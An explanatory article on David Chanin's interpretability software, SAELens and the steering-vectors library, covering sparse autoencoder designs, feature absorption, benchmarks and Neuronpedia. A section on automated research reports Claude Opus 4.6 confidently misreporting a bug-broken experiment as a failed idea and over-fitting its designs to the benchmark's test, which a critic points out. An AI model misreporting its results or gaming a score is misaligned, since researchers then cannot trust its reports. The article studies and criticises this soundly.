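# David Chanin's interpretability software: SAELens and the steering-vectors library

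## Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and the people behind the libraries

David Chanin researches interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Chanin works on two free Python libraries. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a language model's internal state into parts a person may be able to read. The steering-vectors library changes a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to that internal state while the model runs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) lists Chanin's affiliations as University College London, MATS (the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors) and Decode Research, the organisation behind both SAELens and the Neuronpedia website.

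PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, lists eleven projects under Chanin's account, including both libraries, a theorem prover and a database utility. Chanin also publishes research on SAEs and steering vectors, often criticizing these methods. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists Chanin as a co-author of a 2024 study of steering vectors' reliability and of SAEBench, a 2025 suite of tests of SAE quality. Chanin is also first author of the paper that described feature absorption, a way in which SAEs mislead the people who interpret them.

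### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which later layers use as input. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, an activation has 768 numbers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B it has 2,304, according to Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation.

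Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. If the hypothesis holds, adding a direction to the activations should change what the model does, and steering relies on this. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The documentation of Steering Vectors uses the example of sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who believes in healing crystals. The library computes the direction from pairs of contrasting prompts and adds it through hooks, which are functions attached to a layer that can change its output without altering the model's code.

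Steering starts from a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. Finding out which features a model has is harder, partly for geometric reasons. Each layer of GPT-2 Small represents text in a space of 768 dimensions, so if features had to be at right angles to one another, the model could represent at most 768 of them at any layer. That seems far too few for a model of general English text.

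A model can get round this limit through superposition, which uses directions that are nearly perpendicular instead of exactly perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many of these. Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions, and is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. For two random directions in D dimensions, its typical size is about 1/√D, or 0.036 when D is 768. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed 16,384 artificial features into 768 dimensions for their benchmark, and the overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour still averaged only about 0.15.

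Features interfere with each other, so a measurement of how strongly one feature is present also picks up a little of every other feature active at that moment. The model can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once. But reading the activation's 768 numbers one by one reveals little to a person, because each number mixes contributions from many features.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

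An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation a and computes a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of a from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each latent, and the product of that row with the activation measures how far the activation points in the latent's direction. The function σ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a latent "fires" when its value after this step is above zero. The bias b_enc adjusts how large the product must be for the latent to fire. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, â, when it fires, and b_dec adds a baseline common to all activations.

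Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible over many millions of activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the SAE for using many latents. In the standard design, S(f) is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up to use fewer latents. Some designs instead cap the number of latents that can fire, and some add a third term to revive latents that never fire. An SAE has more latents than the activation has numbers, so without the penalty it could copy its input perfectly using latents that correspond to nothing in particular.

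In a small example, each activation is two numbers, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE with three latents has learned exactly these directions, both as rows of W_enc and as columns of W_dec, with all biases at zero and λ = 0.1.

Suppose the first feature is present with strength 2, so a = (2, 0). The encoder's three products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.2. The SAE identifies the right feature out of three from an activation with only two numbers.

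When the first and second features are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The correct two latents fire, but at half strength, because the two features point partly against each other. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as it should be. The squared error is 0.25, the penalty 0.1, and the loss 0.35. Three features in a plane is extreme crowding, and with hundreds of dimensions the overlaps are much smaller. But the example shows why the method needs sparse features, because interference gets worse as more features are active together.

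An SAE's width is its size, measured as the number of latents, which is 3 in the example. Its L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents that fire on a token. The toy SAE fired one latent on the first activation and two on the second, so its L0 is 1.5.

Joseph Bloom published twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small in February 2024, one for each layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each had about 25,000 latents, or 32 for every number in the activation. L0 rose from about 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth, then fell somewhat. GPT-2 Small's prediction loss is normally about 3.3. When Bloom replaced the original activation with each SAE's reconstruction, the loss was between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. So a few dozen latents out of 25,000 carried most of the information the model needed for its next prediction.

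A higher L0 gives a better reconstruction but a longer description to read, and Bloom wrote at the time that it was unclear how many latents one should expect to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later argued in *Sparse but Wrong* against treating the choice of L0 as a matter of taste. They found that an SAE with the wrong L0 fails to separate the model's underlying features, and that when L0 is too low, the SAE blends features that tend to occur together.

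### Feature absorption

Even an SAE with a perfect reconstruction can have latents that do not track the features they appear to track. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described and named one such failure, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over part of its direction. This happens when features form a hierarchy, meaning that one never occurs without the other. Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S.

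The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "short" as a direction h, perpendicular and each of length 1. On the token "short" the activation is s + h. An SAE with one clean latent for each feature fires both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along the diagonal between s and h, it can fire alone at strength √2. The reconstruction is still exact, but L0 on this token drops from 2 to 1 and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. To keep the "starts with S" latent off on "short", the encoder gives it the row s − h, which produces 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". Because "short" always starts with S, merging the two directions never increases the loss.

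Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in an SAE from Gemma Scope, the collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and otherwise looks like a latent for that word in its various spellings. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies roughly the same amount of the feature.

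The researchers then tested whether the model used the "starts with S" component that latent 1085 had absorbed. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" component from 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model used the component, at least for this token. They later detected absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

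These misses are dangerous in practice because they are hard to see. Someone who looks through the examples on which 6510 fires will find many words starting with S and reasonably conclude that the latent tracks the letter. Researchers can at least find the misses by checking how each word is spelled. In a forum comment under the name chanind, Chanin pointed out that there are no reliable labels for when a model is acting deceptively, so nobody can tell whether a "deception" latent failed to fire when it should have.

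### Who has built SAELens

SAELens began as Bloom's research code. Bloom trained the GPT-2 Small SAEs in the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. When announcing them, Bloom warned readers that "my codebase is pretty crazy right now". The GitHub repository was then called *MATS SAE Training*, and its introduction began, "I wasn't planning to share this codebase initially". Bloom explained that other people had found it useful and that it would slowly become "a more serious repo", with proper formatting and tests.

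Chanin did much of that conversion. Safety CLI, a company that tracks security problems in software packages, keeps a copy of the project's early change log, which lists sixteen accepted pull requests (proposed changes) from Chanin's account. They added dependency management, type checking, a contribution guide and many tests, and one restructured the training code. Another set up the `sae_lens` package and its automatic releases, which let people install the library with a single command. The log also shows that Bloom's account merged work on ghost gradients, a technique for reviving latents that never fire, and that Johnny Lin added the code that produces material for Neuronpedia. Others contributed a faster way to compute the starting bias and support for training several SAEs in one run.

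The piwheels *sae-lens* page dates version 0.1.0 to 6 April 2024. The description for that first release, on PyPI's *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page, was still written in the first person by Bloom, who said of the tests, "I have no idea whether they are currently working!" Before the end of that month, a new description on PyPI listed two maintainers, Bloom and Chanin (misspelled "Channin"). PyPI's *SAE Lens* page for version 3.12.0, released in July 2024, lists them both with Chanin's name spelled correctly.

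After that, the project credited more people, first in its citation and later in its list of maintainers. In an early version of the documentation, the recommended citation was Bloom and Chanin (2024), *SAELens Training*. By February 2025 it was Bloom, Tigges and Chanin (2024), *SAELens*, which added Curt Tigges, but the same page still listed only Bloom and Chanin as maintainers. In late 2025, a copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed four maintainers: Bloom, Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin. The recommended citation in Decode Research's current documentation lists the same four people as authors.

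Bloom's forum biography lists co-founding Decode Research as past work and leading the White Box Evaluations team at the UK AI Security Institute as Bloom's current job. On the Neuronpedia blog in January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) described SAELens as "actively developed by David Chanin". Three months later, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) again named only Chanin beside the library's latest addition, the SynthSAEBench benchmark.

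These credits are limited evidence of who did what. A place on the maintainers' list shows that someone was responsible for the project at some date, but not how much code they wrote. The citation is even weaker evidence. Its year has stayed 2024 while its author list has grown from two to three to four, so a reader of the present version could easily suppose that four people launched the library together. A copy of the repository page from December 2025 shows 58 contributors, but the citation it requests, Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), *SAELens*, includes only four of them.

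The change log is better evidence because it links particular changes to particular accounts, but it is incomplete. It names contributors mainly for merged pull requests, and most of the earliest entries have no names. A request that deletes stray system files gets a single line, as does one that reorganises the training loop, and the log doesn't show who had an idea or reviewed the result. The blog's description of Chanin as the active developer comes from the organisation that owns the library, in a post that Chanin co-wrote. The description is probably right anyway, since the dated updates of 2026 fit it, but it covers only the present. The early record suggests that the original design was Bloom's.

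## How SAELens trains autoencoders and tests new designs

To train an SAE, SAELens runs a language model over a large body of text, records its activations at one chosen point, and fits the SAE to them. Training does not change the language model. The worked example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* uses tiny-stories-1L-21M, a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories.

### A training run

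The text comes from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. SAELens can stream it, so training starts before the full dataset has downloaded. The library feeds the model 16 passages of 256 tokens at a time. A hook collects the output of the model's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. This gives one activation of 1,024 numbers per token, so each pass through the model yields 4,096 activations.

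Consecutive tokens come from the same story, so their activations are a poor sample of what the model does in general. SAELens therefore shuffles activations in a buffer before passing them to the SAE. In the tutorial, the buffer holds 64 batches of 4,096, or 262,144 activations, and takes up about a gigabyte of memory.

The SAE then trains for 30,000 steps, adjusting its weights slightly after each batch of 4,096 activations, so the whole run uses 30,000 × 4,096 = 122,880,000 tokens. With 16,384 latents, the encoder and decoder matrices have 16,384 × 1,024 weights each, and the biases bring the total to 33,571,840 parameters. The SAE reads activations from only one point in the language model but has more parameters than the whole model, which has about 21 million, judging by its name.

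The sparsity penalty rises from zero over the first 1,500 steps of training, because a penalty at full strength from the start can leave many latents that never fire. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls over the last 6,000 steps. SAELens can plot L0, reconstruction error and the number of dead latents during training, and it can save checkpoints so that an interrupted run can resume.

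When training ends, the library saves the weights and a settings file. The maintainers suggest starting with values copied from the settings file of an SAE on Hugging Face, because the library's defaults may not suit a real model. They estimate that a decent SAE for a real language model can be trained in hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

SAELens can store the language model's activations on disk, so a researcher who compares many settings doesn't have to run the model over the same text each time. However, the activations from even the small tutorial run would fill about 500 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

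### The version 6 redesign

The maintainers reorganised this pipeline in 2025. Earlier versions kept the options for every SAE design in one configuration, and the maintainers wrote in the SAELens migration guide that new users found so many options confusing and daunting. Version 6 gives each design its own class with only the settings that apply to it. Researchers can also add their own designs by writing new classes.

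The maintainers removed many old options. Some were redundant, such as a second way to set the width, and others had fallen out of use, such as the ghost gradients from the library's early days. In a few cases, they decided that one choice was always right and made it permanent. For example, the L1 penalty now always accounts for the length of each latent's decoder direction. Otherwise, an SAE could halve a latent's value, double the length of its direction, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty.

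But version 6 broke existing code, and the maintainers apologised for this. Anyone who wants to rerun an old experiment that used one of the deleted options needs an old version of the library.

Version 6 also separated SAE training from the code that runs a language model. The maintainers said they did this to support vision models, but the change works for any source of activations, including the artificial ones that Chanin later used to test SAEs.

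### The main designs

The designs differ mostly in how they decide which latents fire. Let z be the encoder's output before that decision, and let dᵢ be the decoder direction of latent i. The L1 design, the oldest in the library, is the standard ReLU one, with each latent's penalty now scaled by the length of its direction:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Penalising the size of latent values has a side effect called shrinkage. In the earlier example with three features in a plane, a latent value of 2 reconstructed the first feature exactly, for a loss of 0.2. A value of 1.95 gives a lower loss of 0.1975, made up of a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195. Training therefore pushes the latent below the value that would reconstruct the feature exactly.

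TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values of z for each token. BatchTopK makes k an average. For a batch of B tokens, it keeps the B × k largest values in the batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. With the default k of 100 and 4,096 tokens, it keeps 409,600 values. After training there may be no batch to compare with, so SAELens saves the SAE with a fixed threshold instead.

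JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

In Google DeepMind's original version, the penalty is λ times the number of latents that fire, whatever their values.

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss. They divide the latents into nested groups, such as the first 4,096, the first 8,192 and all 16,384, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

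loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The loss discourages feature absorption. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not, the smallest group reconstructs "short" badly unless the "starts with S" latent fires on it. SAELens combines this loss with BatchTopK's rule for choosing latents.

The maintainers label BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK as state of the art. They caution that JumpReLU can be tricky to train, and that Matryoshka SAEs need more tuning and are prone to feature hedging, in which a latent mixes features that tend to occur together. They label L1, TopK and Gated SAEs (an earlier attempt to reduce shrinkage) as legacy designs, but still suggest L1 for learning how SAEs work.

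### Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU

Chanin has argued that JumpReLU should outperform BatchTopK because BatchTopK applies one threshold to every latent. But few people outside the large labs trained JumpReLU SAEs, because the original method was hard to use. In Chanin's experience, it needed about 2 billion tokens, roughly 16 times as many as the tutorial run. L0 hardly changed for the first billion or so, and raising the penalty seemed to have no effect. Chanin never got the method to work on a toy model.

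Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. This is difficult when the loss depends on the number of firing latents, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same. DeepMind's method supplies an artificial slope for values within a narrow band around the threshold. If few values fall in the band, there is little signal for adjusting the thresholds.

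Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described how Anthropic trains its JumpReLU SAEs. They replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

A latent of strength 0.1 (with a direction of length 1) adds 0.38λ to the penalty, one of strength 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and any latent stronger than 1 adds almost exactly λ. The penalty therefore pushes weak latents towards zero but hardly shrinks strong ones. Anthropic also used a much wider band, used the artificial slope to adjust all the weights instead of only the thresholds, raised the penalty gradually over the entire run, and added a small extra penalty on latents that fail to fire.

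The notes came without code or benchmarks. Chanin added the method to SAELens and found that it behaved much like L1 training, with L0 responding to changes in the penalty and no need for billions of training tokens. On a toy model, L0 settled near the true number of active features over a range of penalties. At high L0 on Gemma 2 2B, the new SAEs also beat BatchTopK at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents suffice to classify a known concept.

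This is good evidence that the recipe works, but Chanin's account of the older method is based on experience, not a matched comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later returned to DeepMind's method for their 2026 benchmark, using a band 1.0 wide instead of SAELens's earlier default of 0.001, and it trained well on 200 million artificial activations. The wider band may therefore explain much of Anthropic's advantage, unless artificial data is easier.

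### Matching pursuit

In late 2025 SAELens gained a design that works quite differently. A matching pursuit SAE has no encoder matrix. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and then looks for the best fit to what remains. If r₀ = a and each dᵢ has length 1, step t is

i = the latent with the largest dᵢ · rₜ

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − (dᵢ · rₜ)dᵢ

In the example in the plane, matching pursuit leaves a smaller error than the ordinary SAE. When the first two features were both present with strength 1, the ordinary SAE gave each latent a value of 0.5 and left a squared error of 0.25. Matching pursuit also starts by giving the first latent 0.5, but then subtracts that latent's contribution. The second latent now fits better and gets 0.75, which reduces the squared error to 0.19.

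Chanin trained matching pursuit SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. He compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0, either 85 or 265. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions in every comparison, but it did worse than the other two at sparse probing, whether the probes used one latent or sixteen. It also scored much worse on absorption, which was surprising because its inventors had proposed it partly to handle hierarchies of features.

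It was also slow, because each step takes as much computation as an ordinary SAE's whole encoding and the steps must run in order. Training took roughly a day on an H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE, and could take more than 100 hours without a cap on the number of steps. Chanin called the analysis informal, and it covers one layer of one model. Still, the SAELens documentation now recommends that people who just want a useful SAE try something else first.

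### A benchmark with known answers

It is hard to say why matching pursuit failed on Gemma, because nobody has a list of the features Gemma uses. SynthSAEBench, which extends SAELens, avoids this problem by using artificial activations whose features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed it to include the difficulties they expect in a real model.

Some of the benchmark's 16,384 features fire on up to 40% of activations and others on about one in 2,000. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Features in different trees can also be correlated, but more weakly. To make an activation, the program decides which features fire, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions. About 34 features fire at a time.

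SAEs on the benchmark have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow to give every feature a latent. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100. The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times, combining precision (how often the feature is present when its latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The MCC score measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

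Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers reached 0.97, but they had the advantage of training on labels showing when each feature was present. This gap exists even though the features in SynthSAEBench are simple directions. Critics of SAEs have pointed to a similar gap on language models, where one possible defence is that the features may not be simple directions.

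When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the benchmark's features in fewer than the usual 768 dimensions, most designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its F1 and MCC fell. This suggests that it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the activations accurately from the wrong features.

It is less clear how far such results carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stress that the rankings resemble those on real models, with Matryoshka ahead on latent quality and matching pursuit ahead on reconstruction. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by another group, reported a different ranking on the same artificial data. TopK recovered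 the features best and Matryoshka worst, with scores of 0.83 and 0.38 at 100 active latents. That group measured recovery differently and reused settings from its earlier experiments, and 100 is about three times the true number of active features. Its result shows that the ranking depends on the training settings and the recovery measure, but doesn't refute the original ranking.

### Claude's attempt to improve the score

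Short training runs and a clear score make experiments on SynthSAEBench easy to automate. In 2026 Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, a file of instructions and a GPU, and ran it in a loop. In each round Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, matching the linear classifiers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to Chanin's estimated ceiling of 0.87 for a decoder with 4,096 latents.

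Several of the improvements came from options already in Chanin's code or from his hints, such as starting with a large k and lowering it during training, or sorting the latents by how often they fire before forming the Matryoshka groups. Claude's own most striking contribution came from a 2010 paper on LISTA, which Chanin had never heard of. LISTA trains a network to imitate a slow, step-by-step search for sparse codes.

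Claude's version first encodes the activation as usual. It then passes the reconstruction error back through the encoder, adds 0.3 times the result to the first estimate, and chooses the latents again. In the example with two features in the plane, this moves both latents from 0.5 to 0.575, slightly closer to the correct value of 1. One correction worked best. With more than three corrections, reconstruction improved but the latents stopped tracking the true features, much as in matching pursuit.

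Claude also made mistakes. Once, a bug kept an experiment from testing an idea at all, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea had failed. It also tended to keep building on its first successes until Chanin pushed it to try something different.

Another researcher objected that Claude had been optimising against the test, with no data held back for a final check. An AI that tries enough variations will find some that score well by luck. Chanin agreed that this probably explained part of the result, and suspected that Claude had over-fitted its design to this one artificial model. Chanin still thought the approach was worthwhile if even a tenth of the ideas were good, and planned to test them on artificial models with different properties.

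The rise from 0.88 to 0.97 is unlikely to be luck alone, since scores on this benchmark vary little between runs. Over-fitting is the more serious worry, because a correction of exactly 0.3 may suit only these 16,384 features. On language models, that setting seemed to break the SAE, and Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit of smaller corrections from noise. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing, and Chanin later showed in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that SAEBench's scores are unreliable for comparing similar SAEs.

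Other groups have tried related ideas. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs a multi-step encoder from the same 2010 paper for five steps, with little difference between three and ten steps. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) adds learned corrections to a TopK SAE.

The strongest evidence on language models comes from an October 2026 paper with Chanin among its authors, whose affiliations now include the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues proved that when features overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation generally cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present. They illustrate the problem with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the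 roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn hasn't changed.

Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It repeatedly revises its estimate of which latents are on, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. It also changes how the SAE learns its directions, so that the SAE doesn't learn rare features more slowly than common ones. On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND beat the other designs, most of which the researchers trained with SAELens.

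BeFOND also did better on Gemma 2 2B. With about 524,000 latents, a single latent classified concepts with 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. The difference is small but probably real, since repeated training runs varied by only about 0.2 points. The gain was larger on RAVEL, which tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about something while leaving others alone. BeFOND scored 0.83 on it and BatchTopK scored 0.75. BeFOND's repeated revisions require more computation.

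This makes it more plausible that better encoding can help on real models, as Claude's experiment had suggested. But Vafaii and colleagues tested a different method, and Chanin's trials of Claude's design on language models are still inconclusive.

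## Loading shared autoencoders: Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia and reliance on common tools

The SAELens maintainers expect most users to load SAEs that someone else has trained, and the library does this with a single function, `SAE.from_pretrained`.

### Loading one SAE

The function takes a release name, which identifies a collection of SAEs, and an SAE identifier, which picks one SAE from that collection. The main example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* uses the release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and the identifier `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. These select an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream after layer 12. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. SAELens looks up the release in its registry, downloads the weights from Hugging Face, converts them to its own format and returns the SAE.

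An activation of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so the encoder matrix is 2,304 × 16,384 and the decoder matrix is 16,384 × 2,304. With the biases and thresholds, the SAE has about 75.5 million parameters and takes up about 300 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The activations for a passage of 128 tokens form a 1 × 128 × 2,304 array, where the 1 is the number of passages. The `encode` function turns this into a 1 × 128 × 16,384 array of latent values, nearly all of them zero, and `decode` turns those into a 1 × 128 × 2,304 reconstruction.

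To see what a latent does, a researcher can attach the SAE to the running model, set the latent to zero and look at how the model's predictions change. But the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so attaching it changes the predictions too. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists the model's prediction loss as 2.94 without the SAE and 3.05 with it. SAELens can cancel this difference by adding the reconstruction error, a − â, back to the SAE's output, so that the predictions change only when the researcher changes a latent.

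SAELens attaches SAEs to a model using TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's activations. By default, TransformerLens adjusts a model's weights when loading it, which changes its activations. Most SAEs were trained on unadjusted activations, and SAELens warns that the default may break them. Because the adjusted activations have the same shape, the code can run without an error and still report the wrong latents.

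### Weights from other code

SAEs from different laboratories follow different conventions, and a loader has to translate between them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a typical case. During training, their SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it. After training, the researchers use the identity

W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc a + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

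and store the bracket on the right as a new encoder bias. Code that then subtracts b_dec as usual would be subtracting it twice. SAELens has a setting for whether to subtract it, and the loader has to choose correctly.

Users can write their own SAELens loaders for SAEs from other libraries, and the project asks them to contribute good ones. SAELens has separate code for reading SAEs from dictionary_learning, a rival library, according to the change log kept by Safety. SAEs trained with SAELens need no special loader. Anyone can upload such an SAE to Hugging Face, where the repository's name serves as the release name.

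### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind trained the SAE in the example. In July 2024 it announced Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). It also released Mishax, its own tool for much of the underlying work. Version 3.14.0 of SAELens on PyPI added the collection to the registry, including the "canonical" SAEs, which newcomers can use without choosing among several values of L0. SAELens gives users a common way to find, convert and run these SAEs.

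Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three points: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of SAEs, with up to about a million latents on the residual stream. The collection also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, and versions that span several layers, for tracing a computation through the model.

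McDougall and colleagues kept the JumpReLU design but made the penalty grow with the square of the distance between the SAE's L0 and a chosen target, so they could produce SAEs at planned levels of sparsity. For the chat models, they further trained the pretrained models' SAEs on Gemma's answers to real users' prompts.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B chat model recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a medium L0 (between 30 and 60) for most purposes. To attach these SAEs to Gemma 3, SAELens users need a newer interface that the maintainers still describe as a beta.

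### Neuronpedia and Decode Research

A newly loaded SAE has thousands of numbered latents and no descriptions. Neuronpedia has a page for each latent in the SAEs it hosts. The page shows the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, the tokens it makes more likely and how often it fires. Many pages also have an AI-written explanation. A researcher who finds that a latent matters in an experiment can look up its page and test the latent on new text.

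Neuronpedia also lets people search for latents by the meaning of their explanations, or find the ones that fire most on a passage they type in. They can steer a model by strengthening a latent and watch its answers change. Other programs can use the same functions through an API.

Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recounts that before the site covered SAEs, it began in 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs. It then became a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations for the neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game, on Joseph Bloom's advice, to serve researchers. Since March 2025 anyone has been able to run their own copy of the site, optionally with private models and data.

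In January 2026 Chanin and colleagues wrote that Neuronpedia uses SAELens heavily, although it runs several of its models, including Gemma 3, through another library, nnsight. Decode, the organisation behind both projects, raises donations for them on a single page through Ashgro Inc, a non-profit that receives money on behalf of AI safety projects. Neuronpedia's other listed supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic, which also publishes its research demonstrations on the site. Chanin credits MATS and a grant from EPSRC, a British public research funder, with supporting a 2026 paper.

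### How standard is SAELens?

Pages on Hugging Face are good evidence that SAELens is the usual way to load an SAE. The pages for Google's weights give instructions for SAELens, and so does the page for *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a collection by an individual user, dams2005, for another laboratory's model. Google's own example also uses SAELens.

Usage has also grown. In about April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page listed 16,800 SAELens downloads for the previous month. By May 2026, PyPI recorded 18,241 a week, more than four times the earlier rate. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated tests and online notebooks install the library repeatedly. Decode Research's SAELens repository has about 1,220 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks.

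SAELens's rivals are smaller but active. Dictionary_learning had 194 downloads in the month when SAELens had 16,800, but its first packaged release was two months old and its GitHub page had nearly as many stars as SAELens's. Its introduction, copied on Ecosyste.ms, explains how to import JumpReLU SAEs through SAELens. Sparsify, from the research group EleutherAI, has its own loading function and, according to Ecosyste.ms, supports TopK because its developers think it better than the L1 penalty. Overcomplete is aimed mainly at vision models.

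SAELens is less clearly the standard tool for training SAEs than for loading them. DeepMind trained the most widely shared collections with its own code, and EleutherAI trains SAEs with sparsify. The BeFOND comparison used SAELens for training, but Chanin took part in it.

### What shared tools save and spread

The most obvious benefit is that researchers save the compute needed to train their own SAEs, so a student with one GPU can study SAEs for a 27-billion-parameter model. Shared weights also let researchers check one another's measurements. When Chanin reran SAEBench on the Gemma Scope SAE from the example, nine scores could be compared with results others had published earlier, and eight of them matched to within 0.012.

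Researchers tend to study models that already have SAEs. Chanin's test of matching pursuit, the language-model tests of BeFOND and much of the SAEBench audit all used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. One of SAEBench's tests, RAVEL, comes with data for that model only. Chanin has tried to widen the choice by training SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, all now on Neuronpedia. He had earlier released several Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma models in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*. These releases give researchers more options, but they also make the field depend even more on one person.

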